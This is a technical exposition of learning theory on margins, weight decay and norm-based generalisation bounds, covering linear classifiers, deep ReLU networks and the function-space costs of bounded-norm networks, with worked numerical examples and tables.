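Support vector machines combine a squared-norm penalty, weighted by λ, with the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − m) for an example with margin m. The total loss is zero once every margin reaches 1. If some w achieves this and λ is small enough, the solution is the smallest such w. The nearest examples are then as far from the boundary as possible, because their distance from it is 1/‖w‖.

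The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so the weights grow without limit as λ shrinks. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that their direction still converges to that of the largest-margin separator. Take two weight vectors of norm 1 whose smallest margins on the training set are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ > m₂, and multiply both by t. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), summed over the training set, the first has a total loss of at most n·e^(−t·m₁). The second has at least e^(−t·m₂), from its worst example alone. The first is therefore certain to have the lower loss once

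t > log(n)/(m₁ − m₂)

As λ goes to zero, the norm passes every such threshold, so no direction with a smaller margin can remain the best. This holds only if the loss falls fast enough. With a loss of 1/m, for example, a somewhat smaller margin raises the loss by only a fixed factor however large t becomes, so the limit need not be the largest-margin separator.

The two inputs from the ridge example, (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), show how slow the convergence is. Suppose both belong to class +1, and minimise

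e^(−2w₁) + e^(−0.5w₂) + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Smallest margin divided by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.232 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 3.78 | 1.92 | 0.444 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.01 | 18.97 | 3.16 | 0.477 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12.55 | 44.88 | 3.58 | 0.482 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 4 | 0.485 |

At λ = 1 the penalty keeps w₂ small because the second input is short, just as in ridge regression. As λ falls, w₂ has to grow faster than w₁ to give the second input the same margin as the first. The margin gets close to its maximum well before the weight vector gets close to the direction that maximises it.

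Larger datasets can require even larger weights to approach the limit. With 10,000 examples of norm at most 1 and smallest margins of 0.10 and 0.09, the inequality guarantees that the larger-margin separator has the lower loss only beyond a norm of 921. If 0.10 is the largest margin available, λ would have to be below 10⁻³⁹ for the weights to grow that large. This threshold is a worst case, and the larger-margin separator may have the lower loss at a much smaller norm, but *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that with any fixed λ > 0 the solution is generally not the largest-margin one.

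The same work proves that gradient descent without a penalty also converges to the largest-margin direction, though only logarithmically in the number of steps. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) extends the correspondence to other losses that decrease to zero. So weight decay leads to the largest-margin solution in the limit, but a large margin in a trained linear model is not evidence that weight decay produced it.

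The largest margin is not necessarily the best choice either. Rosset and colleagues left the question open, though they expected more strongly regularised models to predict better in practice. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* argues that maximising the margin in a high-dimensional space is likely to overfit and that a larger λ may be preferable. The margin bound gives a reason. Suppose 1% of the training examples lie so close to the other class that they keep BX/γ at 20. With n = 10,000, the middle term is then 0.4. If ignoring those examples doubles γ, the middle term falls to 0.2 while the first term rises by only 0.01. A model with a vanishing penalty can't make this trade-off because it must classify every training example correctly.

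### Sparse and dense targets

The Euclidean norm is also called the l2 norm. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and its ball has corners on the axes, where most weights are zero. Over an l1 ball of radius W, the largest value of w·s is W times the largest absolute entry of s. Each entry is a random walk of its own. With d features, allowing for both signs, there are 2d walks to compare, and the largest of them exceeds the typical one only by a logarithmic factor. If no input entry exceeds X∞ in absolute value, the result is

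Rad ≤ W·X∞·√(2 log(2d)/n)

This bound does depend on the number of features, but going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 features raises the bound by only 38%. Awasthi and colleagues give an example in which this logarithmic dependence is unavoidable. With ten training examples and 1,024 features, one for each possible pattern of ten signs, some feature always matches the random labels exactly.

Which ball is better depends on the target. Suppose there are 10,000 features with values ±1 and 10,000 training examples. Every input then has l2 norm 100 but no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. In one task, a single feature equals the label and the rest are noise, so the weight vector (1, 0, 0, …) gives every example a margin of 1. In the other, each feature independently agrees with the label 60% of the time, and a good classifier averages the features with weights of 1/10,000. Its margins cluster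 tightly around 0.2, so we can take γ = 0.1. The middle term of the margin bound is then as follows.

| Target | l1 ball | l2 ball |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant feature | 0.09 | 2 |
| Many weak features | 0.89 | 0.2 |

The l2 bound fails on the first task because the irrelevant features give the inputs a large l2 norm. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* shows that the method has this weakness too, not only the bound. The number of examples logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features under an l1 penalty, but at least linearly in the worst case under an l2 penalty. The linear lower bound applies to any method whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated. Rotation can turn a target with one relevant feature into one that depends on many, so such a method cannot benefit from sparsity.

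Rosset and colleagues' theorem also covers the l1 penalty, but the limit is then a different separator, the one with the largest margin for a given l1 norm. The effect of preferring small weights therefore depends on which norm measures their size. Weight decay uses the l2 norm, which suits targets whose dependence is spread over many features.

### The premises of the linear argument

To explain good test performance by small weights, the argument for linear models needs all of the following:

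1. The training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test cases.
2. The radius and the margin are fixed before anyone sees the data, or the bound allows for every value that might be chosen afterwards.
3. The features are fixed too, and no feature vector has a norm above X. Training changes only w.
4. The prediction is linear in w, so halving the weights halves every score, and the norm of the weights limits how strongly the function can respond to its inputs.
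5. The loss depends on the size of the scores at a limited rate, or, if only the decisions matter, one measures the norm relative to a margin.
6. Training ends with few examples below the margin and with BX/γ well below √n/2, since otherwise the bound is vacuous.
7. The worst generalisation gap in the ball is close to the gap of the function that training finds. The bound is valid without this, but it may then be far too pessimistic to explain the actual test error.

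## Norms that measure the complexity of a deep network

In a deep network the effects of the layers' weights multiply, so the norm of the weights is a less reliable guide to the function than in a linear model. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying every weight in one layer by c and dividing every weight in the next by c leaves the output, and therefore the test error, unchanged. If a measure of complexity changes under this rescaling, two networks that compute the same function can get different bounds.

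### One function with many norms

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂)

Suppose training starts with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in W₁ and with W₂ = (1, 1), and ends with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) in W₁ and with W₂ = (2, 1). The table compares the trained weights with two rescaled versions. The first multiplies W₁ by 10 and divides W₂ by 10. The second multiplies only the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and sums these products, which gives 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 for the trained weights.

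| Measure | Original weights | Whole layer rescaled | One unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 500.05 | 105.04 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 1.41 | 21.06 | 9.09 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 5 | 5 | 10.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | 4.47 | 4.47 | 10.2 |
| Path norm | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three networks compute the same function. Rescaling a whole layer changes the sum of squares and the distance from the initial weights, but not the products. Rescaling one unit changes the products as well, and only the path norm stays the same.

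Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so among networks that compute the same function it favours those with balanced layers. Let P be the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L·P^(2/L)

with equality when all layers have the same norm. As Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2015, rescaling can always bring a ReLU network to equality. For the functions a network can compute, limiting the sum of squares to S is therefore the same as limiting P to (S/L)^(L/2). In the example, the smallest possible sum of squares is 8, with all four nonzero weights equal to √2, and P is then 4. Bounds that depend on P thus apply to weight decay too, but with an exponent that grows with depth.

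As with linear classifiers, only the norm relative to the margin γ matters for the error rate. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues note that under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the weights can keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, so the raw norm depends mostly on when training stopped.

### Group norms and the cost of depth

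The 2015 bound covers a whole family of norms. For each unit, take the l_p norm of its incoming weights, (Σ|w|ᵖ)^(1/p), and then the l_q norm of the results over all units in the layer. With p = q = 2 this group norm is the Frobenius norm. With p = 1 and q = ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, which is the quantity Bartlett limited in 1996. If P now stands for the product of the group norms over the layers, and h for the width, then

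Rad ≤ P · (2hᵉ)^(L−1) · Rad₁, where e = max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)

Rad₁ is the complexity of linear functions whose weights have l_p norm at most 1. For the Frobenius norm, e is zero and Rad₁ is at most X/√n, so

Rad ≤ 2^(L−1) · P · X/√n

The proof removes one layer at a time. For a given setting of the lower layers, the best top layer points along the signed sum of the hidden outputs, as in the linear calculation. That sum is longest when a single unit has the whole norm of the layer below, so the bound does not depend on the width. Removing the ReLU multiplies the bound by 2, because the unit's signed sum may be positive or negative and the bound must cover both cases. After L − 1 steps, only a linear model is left.

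The width disappears from the bound when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1. Weight decay (p = q = 2) meets this condition with equality. A limit on the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights (p = 2, q = ∞) fails it, and in networks of three or more layers such a limit does not restrict the class of functions unless the width is limited too. This is because a hidden unit can be replaced with h identical copies, which a unit in an added layer averages with weights of 1/h. The output is unchanged and each copy has the same norm as the original, but the averaging unit's weights have a Euclidean norm of only 1/√h. With h = 100, each layer added in this way makes the product of the layers' norms ten times smaller. A wide enough network can therefore fit any labels with an arbitrarily small product. Averaging copies does not reduce the product of Frobenius norms, because the h copies raise the norm of their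 own layer by a factor of √h.

A limit on the Frobenius norms still leaves a strong dependence on depth. Neyshabur and colleagues prove this with a network that can produce every possible labelling of the N = 2ᵈ inputs whose d coordinates are all ±1. In a version with outputs 1 and 0, the first layer has one unit for each of the N points. The unit for point v computes ReLU(v·x − (d − 1)), which is 1 at v and 0 at all the other points. The second layer adds up the units whose points should be labelled 1. If the threshold d − 1 is counted as a weight, each first-layer unit has norm at most d, so P is at most √N·d·√N = N·d. Adding more layers, each with a single unit of weight 1, changes neither the function nor P.

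Rescaling can give every layer the same Frobenius norm. If that norm is at most 2, ten layers allow a product of norms P = 1,024, which is enough for every labelling of 128 points, since 128 × 7 = 896. Twenty layers allow P = 1,048,576, which is enough for 65,536 points, since 65,536 × 16 = 1,048,576, while the sum of squared weights only doubles, from 40 to 80. Any valid bound based on depth and overall norm must cover these networks, so the number of examples it requires must grow exponentially with depth.

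For the version of the path norm in the table, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on width but also contains the factor 2^(L−1). If the path norm sums the squares of the products instead of their absolute values, the bound depends on width again. They also noticed that, for any function, there is a network with the smallest possible path norm in which every hidden unit feeds only one other unit. The path norm therefore doesn't favour reusing features, which is one of the main reasons people expect depth to help.

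### From 2ᴸ to √L

The factor 2^(L−1) comes from the proof, and Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced it to about √L:

Rad ≤ (√(2L·log 2) + 1) · P · X/√n

At ten layers the factor in front of P is 4.7 instead of 512. They peel off the layers as before, but inside an exponential. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n·Rad ≤ (1/t) · log E[ sup over f of exp(t·Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)) ]

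Each layer still costs a factor of 2, and these multiply to 2ᴸ, but the logarithm turns 2ᴸ into L·log 2. What remains is the random walk of signed inputs from the linear case, which rarely strays far from its average length. The result is

n·Rad ≤ (L·log 2)/t + t·P²X²n/2 + P·X·√n

A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second one large. The best compromise gives the bound above.

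Golowich and colleagues then removed the explicit dependence on depth by also assuming that P/Γ is bounded, where Γ is a lower bound on the product of the spectral norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank one, meaning that it stretches vectors in a single direction and sends the perpendicular ones to zero. If P/Γ is bounded and the network is deep, some early layer must have nearly equal norms, so a rank-one matrix can replace it with little effect on the output. This matrix passes on a single number, so the rest of the network is a function of one number, and such functions have low complexity however many layers compute them.

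This version of the bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/4) rather than 1/√n, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. Even ignoring its logarithmic factors, it is smaller than the √L version only when L exceeds √n, which means more than 100 layers when n = 10,000.

P remains in both versions. Golowich and colleagues call a constant P a restrictive assumption in practice, because P grows as 2ᴸ when each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2. They also proved that, for some data and some losses, the complexity is of order P·X/(γ√n). A proof that uses only the norm of each layer therefore can't remove the product in general. For depths above one, their construction needs an activation function that acts on a whole layer jointly, so it doesn't show this for ReLU networks.

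### Spectral norms and a reference network

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced the Frobenius norms in the product with spectral norms, which can be much smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + Õ( X·R·log(h)/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) )

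where Õ leaves out constants and some logarithms, and

R = (Πₖ ‖Wₖ‖_σ) · (Σₖ (‖Wₖ − Mₖ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wₖ‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The product of the layers' spectral norms, Πₖ ‖Wₖ‖_σ, limits how much the output can change when the input moves by one unit, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the Euclidean norms of a matrix's rows, with one row per unit. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), this norm is 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40, and dividing by the spectral norm of 6.71 gives a ratio of 1.40. If all L layers have the same ratio a, the second factor of R is L^(3/2)·a. This ratio can depend on the layer's width. For example, an h × h rotation matrix has spectral norm 1 and h rows of norm 1, so its ratio is h.

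The reference matrices Mₖ can be any matrices chosen before seeing the data. The simplest choice is zero, in which case rescaling whole layers doesn't change R. Using the initial weights instead makes the bound small for networks whose weights changed little during training. For a residual network, whose layers add their results to their inputs, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix.

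The form of R follows from the proof, which replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The error made at one layer is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each later layer, which is why R contains a product of spectral norms. The number of possible networks is the product of the lengths of the lists, so its logarithm is a sum over layers. Balancing the errors across layers gives the powers 2/3 and 3/2.

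The product still grows exponentially with depth. If every spectral norm is 2, the product is 32 at depth 5 and 1,024 at depth 10. The number of examples needed grows with the square of R, so going from five to ten layers multiplies that number by 1,024, before counting the second factor. The margin would cancel this increase if it grew as much as the product. But real inputs are usually stretched much less than the product allows, because the ten-layer network stretches an input 1,024 times only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most and the ReLUs remove nothing.

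Spectral norms alone can't give a bound that is independent of width, because Golowich and colleagues' lower bound for them contains a factor of √h, where h is the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) removes the dependence on width by limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, but the number of examples needed can be enormous. For linear predictors with many outputs and a Frobenius norm of at most B, the number needed for accuracy ε grows roughly as 2 to the power (B/ε)², which is about 10³⁰ when B/ε = 10.

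### The Fisher–Rao norm

A more radical answer to the rescaling problem is to measure the function instead of the weights. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, defined the Fisher–Rao norm of a weight vector w by

‖w‖²_FR = E[ (w·∇ℓ)² ]

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the weights. The dot product w·∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. In a ReLU network without thresholds, multiplying every weight by 1 + ε multiplies the output by (1 + ε)ᴸ, so the output changes at the rate L·f(x). For a single output and the loss |f(x) − y|, whose slope is ±1, the formula becomes

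‖w‖_FR = L·√(E[f(x)²])

The weights appear only through the function they compute, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same Fisher–Rao norm. For the small example network, with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely, it is 4 under every rescaling. (Despite its name it is not a true norm, because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.)

Liang and colleagues proved that ‖w‖_FR/L is at most the product of spectral norms, the group norms or the path norm, once each includes a suitable factor for the size of the inputs. A small value of any of these therefore guarantees a small Fisher–Rao norm, but the reverse does not hold.

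This generality makes it hard to turn the Fisher–Rao norm into a bound. If a network outputs exactly the correct label, +1 or −1, on each training example, its Fisher–Rao norm measured on the training set is L, whether the labels are real or random, so limiting this norm alone cannot exclude networks that fit noise. Liang and colleagues proved a complexity bound proportional to √(d/n) for linear networks, but the number of inputs d also restricts that class. Their bound for ReLU networks adds a term for how far functions in the Fisher–Rao ball can be from those in a smaller ball, such as one of limited spectral norms, and they do not show that this term is small.

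### Weak weight decay and the largest margin

These bounds concern networks that have small norms relative to their margins, but do not show that weight decay finds such networks. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that it does in one limit. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on the training set after dividing all the weights by their total Euclidean norm. If the network can classify every training example correctly and is trained with the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖², then as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum approaches the largest value that any weights of the same architecture can reach.

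The argument extends Rosset and colleagues' result for linear models. It needs the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the output by a fixed power of t. A ReLU network without thresholds qualifies, with power L. In the linear case, a larger margin guaranteed a lower loss once the norm t exceeded log(n)/(m₁ − m₂). With L layers the condition is

tᴸ > log(n)/(m₁ − m₂)

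For 10,000 examples and margins of 0.10 and 0.09, the required norm falls from 921 in the linear model to 9.7 in a three-layer network. However, normalised margins tend to be smaller in deeper networks, because the layers share the total norm.

Wei and colleagues combined this with Golowich and colleagues' bound. If the total norm is 1, then P is at most L^(−L/2), so the complexity term for the largest normalised margin γ* is of order

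X / (γ* · L^((L−1)/2) · √n)

The width does not appear in this bound, and widening the network cannot loosen it, because a wider network can set its extra weights to zero and so has a γ* at least as large. In a linear model, by contrast, extra features increase the input norm X.

The same work compares a network trained with weight decay to a method with fixed features. Each input has d coordinates. If the label is +1, the first coordinate is ±1 and the second is 0. If the label is −1, the first is 0 and the second is ±1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs that have nothing to do with the label. Four hidden units are enough to compute

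f(x) = |x₁| − |x₂|

because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function has margin 1 on every example. The balanced version of the network has a sum of squares of 8, and the output of a two-layer network scales with the square of the total norm, so the normalised margin is 1/8. The input norm is √(d − 1). Putting both into the formula gives a complexity term of at most about 5.7·√(d/n), again without the unspecified constant. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to d.

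The fixed-feature method is the neural tangent kernel. Its features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at their random initial values. A very wide network that starts with large weights and trains without a penalty behaves approximately like this kernel. Wei and colleagues proved that, with up to d² examples (a million when d = 1,000), the kernel's error rate almost certainly stays above some positive constant. The kernel spreads its norm over very many random features and would need a very large norm to concentrate on the two informative coordinates. The network can turn its hidden units towards those coordinates.

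This proves that a penalised network can beat its own kernel, but not that it can beat every network trained without weight decay. Some of those also learn new features, for example if they start from small weights. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network with λ = 0.0005 and with λ = 0, using 200 examples with 20 inputs each, labelled by another network with ten hidden units. Averaged over 20 trials, weight decay gave higher test accuracy and a larger normalised margin. But they had deliberately started from large weights, and without the penalty few hidden units changed which examples they responded to, so the simulation again compared weight decay with nearly fixed features.

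The theorem also requires the global minimum. Wei and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks of infinite width, a noisy form of gradient descent comes close to this minimum in a polynomial number of steps. They left finite-width networks to future work.

Bartlett and colleagues found no comparable effect on real images. When they trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with several strengths of weight decay, the distribution of margins divided by R did not visibly improve. Ordinary weight decay therefore need not improve the ratio in the spectral bound. This is consistent with the theorem of Wei and colleagues, which normalises by the total Euclidean norm and concerns the global minimum as λ approaches zero.

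### Convolutions, low rank and vacuous bounds

Later bounds use more of the network's structure. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. If the layer is written as an ordinary matrix, the filter's weights appear once for every position, so with 32 × 32 positions the matrix's Frobenius norm is 32 times the filter's. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that counts each filter's norm only once and measures it as a distance from the initial weights.

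Other work uses low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of its stretch factors that are not zero. Trained layers often have many stretch factors close to zero. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) proved bounds that count parameters for the large stretch factors of each layer and use a norm for the small ones. If every layer has width h and rank r, the number of examples needed is of order h·r·L², compared with h²·L² for a bound that counts all the weights. The cutoff between large and small factors can differ between layers and can be chosen after training. They also proved a version that replaces part of the product of spectral norms with the largest hidden outputs measured on the training set, which are usually much smaller than the product allows.

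The table describes a network with ten 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 1. It gives the number of examples at which each complexity term falls to 1, leaving out unspecified constants and logarithms. We assume X/γ = 1, which is close to the best such a network can achieve, and use Mₖ = 0 in the spectral bound. In the first case, every stretch factor is 1. In the second, each matrix has 20 stretch factors equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, and its rows are equally long.

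| Bound | Full rank | Rank 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms with 2^(L−1) (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 3 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frobenius norms with √L (Golowich and colleagues) | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Spectral norms (Bartlett and colleagues) | 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Number of weights | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Rank (Ledent and colleagues) | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁶ |

The improvements are very large, but even the rank-based bound would be vacuous by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. This is despite the generous assumption that the spectral norms are 1. In the full-rank case, none of the norm bounds is better than a bound based on the number of weights.

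Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively. They mention recent norm-based bounds for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but leave extending their own low-rank results to transformers for future work.

Some bounds for trained networks are non-vacuous, but most of these depend on compressing the network or on using part of the data to choose a reference, so their small size does not come from the norm. Ledent and colleagues single out a 2022 bound by Biggs and Guedj whose main term consists of Frobenius norms, with no additional factor for the width. It is non-vacuous in several cases, but it covers only two-layer networks with particular smooth activation functions. It is also a PAC-Bayes bound, so its training error is an average over randomly perturbed networks rather than the error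 of the single trained network.

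## Which functions a network with small weights can compute

A norm bound can be vacuous even though the norm ball behind it leaves out a great many functions. To find out which ones, we have to ask how large the weights must be for a network to compute a given function. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and weight decay favours the smallest of them. The representation cost of a function f is therefore

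C_L(f) = smallest value of (1/L)·(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)

over all networks of depth L, of any width, that compute f. The norms are Frobenius norms, and dividing by L only rescales λ. If no finite network computes f exactly, the cost is the smallest limit over networks that approach f ever more closely. The sum leaves out the biases, the constants that each unit adds before applying the ReLU.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, argued that a very wide network minimises this cost along with the training loss. If training reaches the global minimum, weight decay selects the function with the lowest R̂(f) + λ·C_L(f), up to a constant factor in λ, so the problem can be stated in terms of functions rather than weights.

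### From squared weights to absolute values

A two-layer ReLU network is a sum of hidden units of the form a·ReLU(w·x + b). Each unit costs ½(a² + ‖w‖²). As with whole layers, the cheapest rescaling is the balanced one, with |a| = ‖w‖, and the unit then costs |a|·‖w‖. Call this product the size of the unit. Then

C₂(f) = smallest value of Σᵢ |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖

and a penalty on the squares of the weights amounts to an l1 penalty on the sizes of the hidden units.

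This changes how many units the solution needs. Suppose the hidden weights are fixed, as in a kernel method, and only the output weights are trainable. Replacing a unit of output weight a with k copies of weight a/k then lowers the penalty from a² to a²/k, so the penalty is lower when the output is spread over many units. When both layers are trainable, the same split leaves the total size unchanged, so it doesn't lower the penalty. Savarese and colleagues note that, with n training examples, some global minimum uses at most n + 1 hidden units, however wide the network is. Other minima may use more, because splitting a unit doesn't raise the penalty.

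A second consequence is that the functions with cost at most B form a convex set, even though the training loss is not convex in the weights. These functions are the sums of units whose sizes add up to at most B, plus any constant, together with the limits of such sums. For a convex loss and a wide enough two-layer network, the argument for replacing a constraint with a penalty in linear models therefore also applies here, with functions in place of weights.

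### The cost of a bend

For one input, Savarese and colleagues found the cost exactly:

C₂(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

Here f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. If f has corners, the integral adds up the absolute changes of slope at the corners.

The easier half of the proof shows that the cost can't be lower. After rescaling, every unit has w = 1 or w = −1 and size |a|. Each unit's slope changes by a at a single point, so the slope changes in f add up to at most Σ|aᵢ|. Far to the right only the units with w = 1 are active, and far to the left only those with w = −1. The sum of the two end slopes is therefore the total of a over the units with w = 1 minus the total over the others. Its absolute value also can't exceed Σ|aᵢ|. The harder half of the proof shows that networks can always reach the larger of these two lower bounds, or come as close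 to it as we like.

The end slopes matter for functions with few bends. The line f(x) = x has no bends, but its weight penalty is 2 because a ReLU network has to represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Now take a hat of height 1 on the interval from −1 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The slope of a hat function whose height equals its half-width goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0. The changes have sizes 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. A hat of height h and half-width ε has slopes of ±h/ε, so its changes add up to 4h/ε, which is 400 for height 1 and half-width 0.01. An isolated spike therefore requires a large weight norm, and a function that passes through one mislabelled point while following the trend everywhere else needs such a spike.

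The same calculation applies to pure noise. Suppose n points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and have random normal labels with standard deviation 0.3. The smallest norm of any curve through them averages about 42 with ten points and about 5,700 with 100, because there are more points and they are closer together. The wave sin(2πx) has norm 8π, or about 25, on the same interval, however many points lie on it. A ball of radius 30 therefore contains the wave but not a curve through the 100 noisy labels. In this setting, limiting the weights excludes functions that fit noise, as the constraint reading of weight decay requires.

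Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives an exact fit with the smallest weight norm, if one chooses the two end slopes well. Other solutions can exist because, where the curve keeps bending in the same direction, it can bend gradually instead of at a corner without altering the total change of slope. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both reached the minimum norm of 4.35 but computed different functions. Weight decay penalises both equally, so any tendency to learn one rather than the other must come from the way the network trains.

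These results depend on leaving the biases out of the penalty. Moving the hat from 0 to 1,000 changes only the biases, so the penalty stays the same. If the penalty included them, a unit with w = 1 and bias b would have size |a|·√(1 + b²), and the hat at 1,000 would have a total size of about 4,000. Weight decay on the biases therefore penalises bends far from the origin more heavily, regardless of how complicated the function is.

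### Many inputs

With d inputs, a hidden unit bends along a whole hyperplane, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. In two dimensions this is a straight line that goes on for ever. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, worked out the cost for this case. To keep the formula simple, they let the network add a linear function of the inputs at no cost. In the form that Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give, the formula is

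C₂(f) = c_d · ‖ℛ(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f‖₁, where c_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1))

The Laplacian Δ adds up the second derivatives of f in all coordinate directions. For a single ReLU unit it is zero everywhere except on the hyperplane where the unit bends, so Δf is the sum of the bends of all the units. The Radon transform ℛ integrates a function over every hyperplane, much as a CT scanner measures density along many lines through a body. The remaining power of the Laplacian, (d − 1)/2, is the sharpening filter that scanners use to reconstruct an image. Together these operations recover how much f bends along each hyperplane, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute amounts. With one input the formula reduces to ∫|f″(x)| dx.

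Some of the one-dimensional results carry over to higher dimensions. Ongie and colleagues calculated that smooth round bumps of fixed height and radius ε need a sum of squared weights of about 1/ε, up to a constant factor, in any dimension. They also proved that this sum is finite for a function of d inputs if its derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, that means derivatives up to order 3,073. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a single ReLU unit has a corner and needs only small weights.

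The surprise is that some simple functions cost infinitely much. Consider the pyramid

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

The edges of the pyramid ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) are finite line segments. Each hidden unit in a two-layer network bends along an entire infinite line, and units that bend along other lines can't cancel the part beyond the segment. No finite two-layer network therefore computes the pyramid, and networks that approximate it more and more closely need weights that grow without limit. A three-layer network can compute it with five hidden units: four give |x₁| and |x₂|, and the fifth gives the pyramid. After balancing the layers, the sum of squared weights is about 7.6.

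### How this differs from a kernel space

A kernel method also penalises the norm of a function, but no kernel has the norm that weight decay induces on two-layer networks, as Ongie and colleagues point out. Kernel norms come from an inner product and so satisfy

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖²

Two hat functions of height 1 that don't overlap each have norm 4, while their sum and their difference both have norm 8. The left-hand side is then 128 and the right-hand side is 64.

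In a kernel space, k perpendicular functions of norm 1 add up to a function of norm √k, so a ball can contain functions made of many small parts. For a network, the weight penalty for k separate hats is k times the penalty for one. The l2 and l1 balls of linear models differ in the same way, except that the network also learns its features. According to Ongie and Parhi, functions in the network's function space can be irregular only if they vary in few directions. That suits data in which a few combinations of the inputs matter, provided that training can find them.

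A function with a small norm can also be approximated with few units. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, study a version of the norm in which units that are active only near the edge of the domain count less. They prove that m units can approximate any function in this space with a root-mean-square error of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). Halving the error therefore takes at most four times as many units in any dimension.

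Even when a network with a small norm can compute a function, learning that function from data can be much harder. Li and colleagues also studied the smallest-norm function that exactly fits noise-free labels. Let h be the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest training input. The worst-case error falls as h^(3/4). It falls no faster if the training inputs keep a distance proportional to h from the edge of the domain. Halving the error therefore means dividing h by about 2.5, which in ten dimensions takes about 10,000 times as many evenly spread inputs.

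All this relies on ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Activations such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smoothed ReLU) don't have this property, and Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, warn that a quantity based directly on the size of the weights may then not be a proper norm. They instead weight each unit by a function of its incoming weights and bias that grows at least as fast as the activation.

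### Depth and low rank

Depth changes the cost even without ReLUs. A deep linear network computes f(x) = Jx, where J is the product W_L···W₁. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the stretch factors of J, also called its singular values, the cost is

C_L(f) = Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L)

Each direction can have its own chain of L weights whose product is σᵢ, and the chain with the smallest sum of squared weights uses L equal weights of σᵢ^(1/L). Results on matrix factorisation, which Ongie and Parhi review, show that no other factorisation has a smaller sum than these chains combined.

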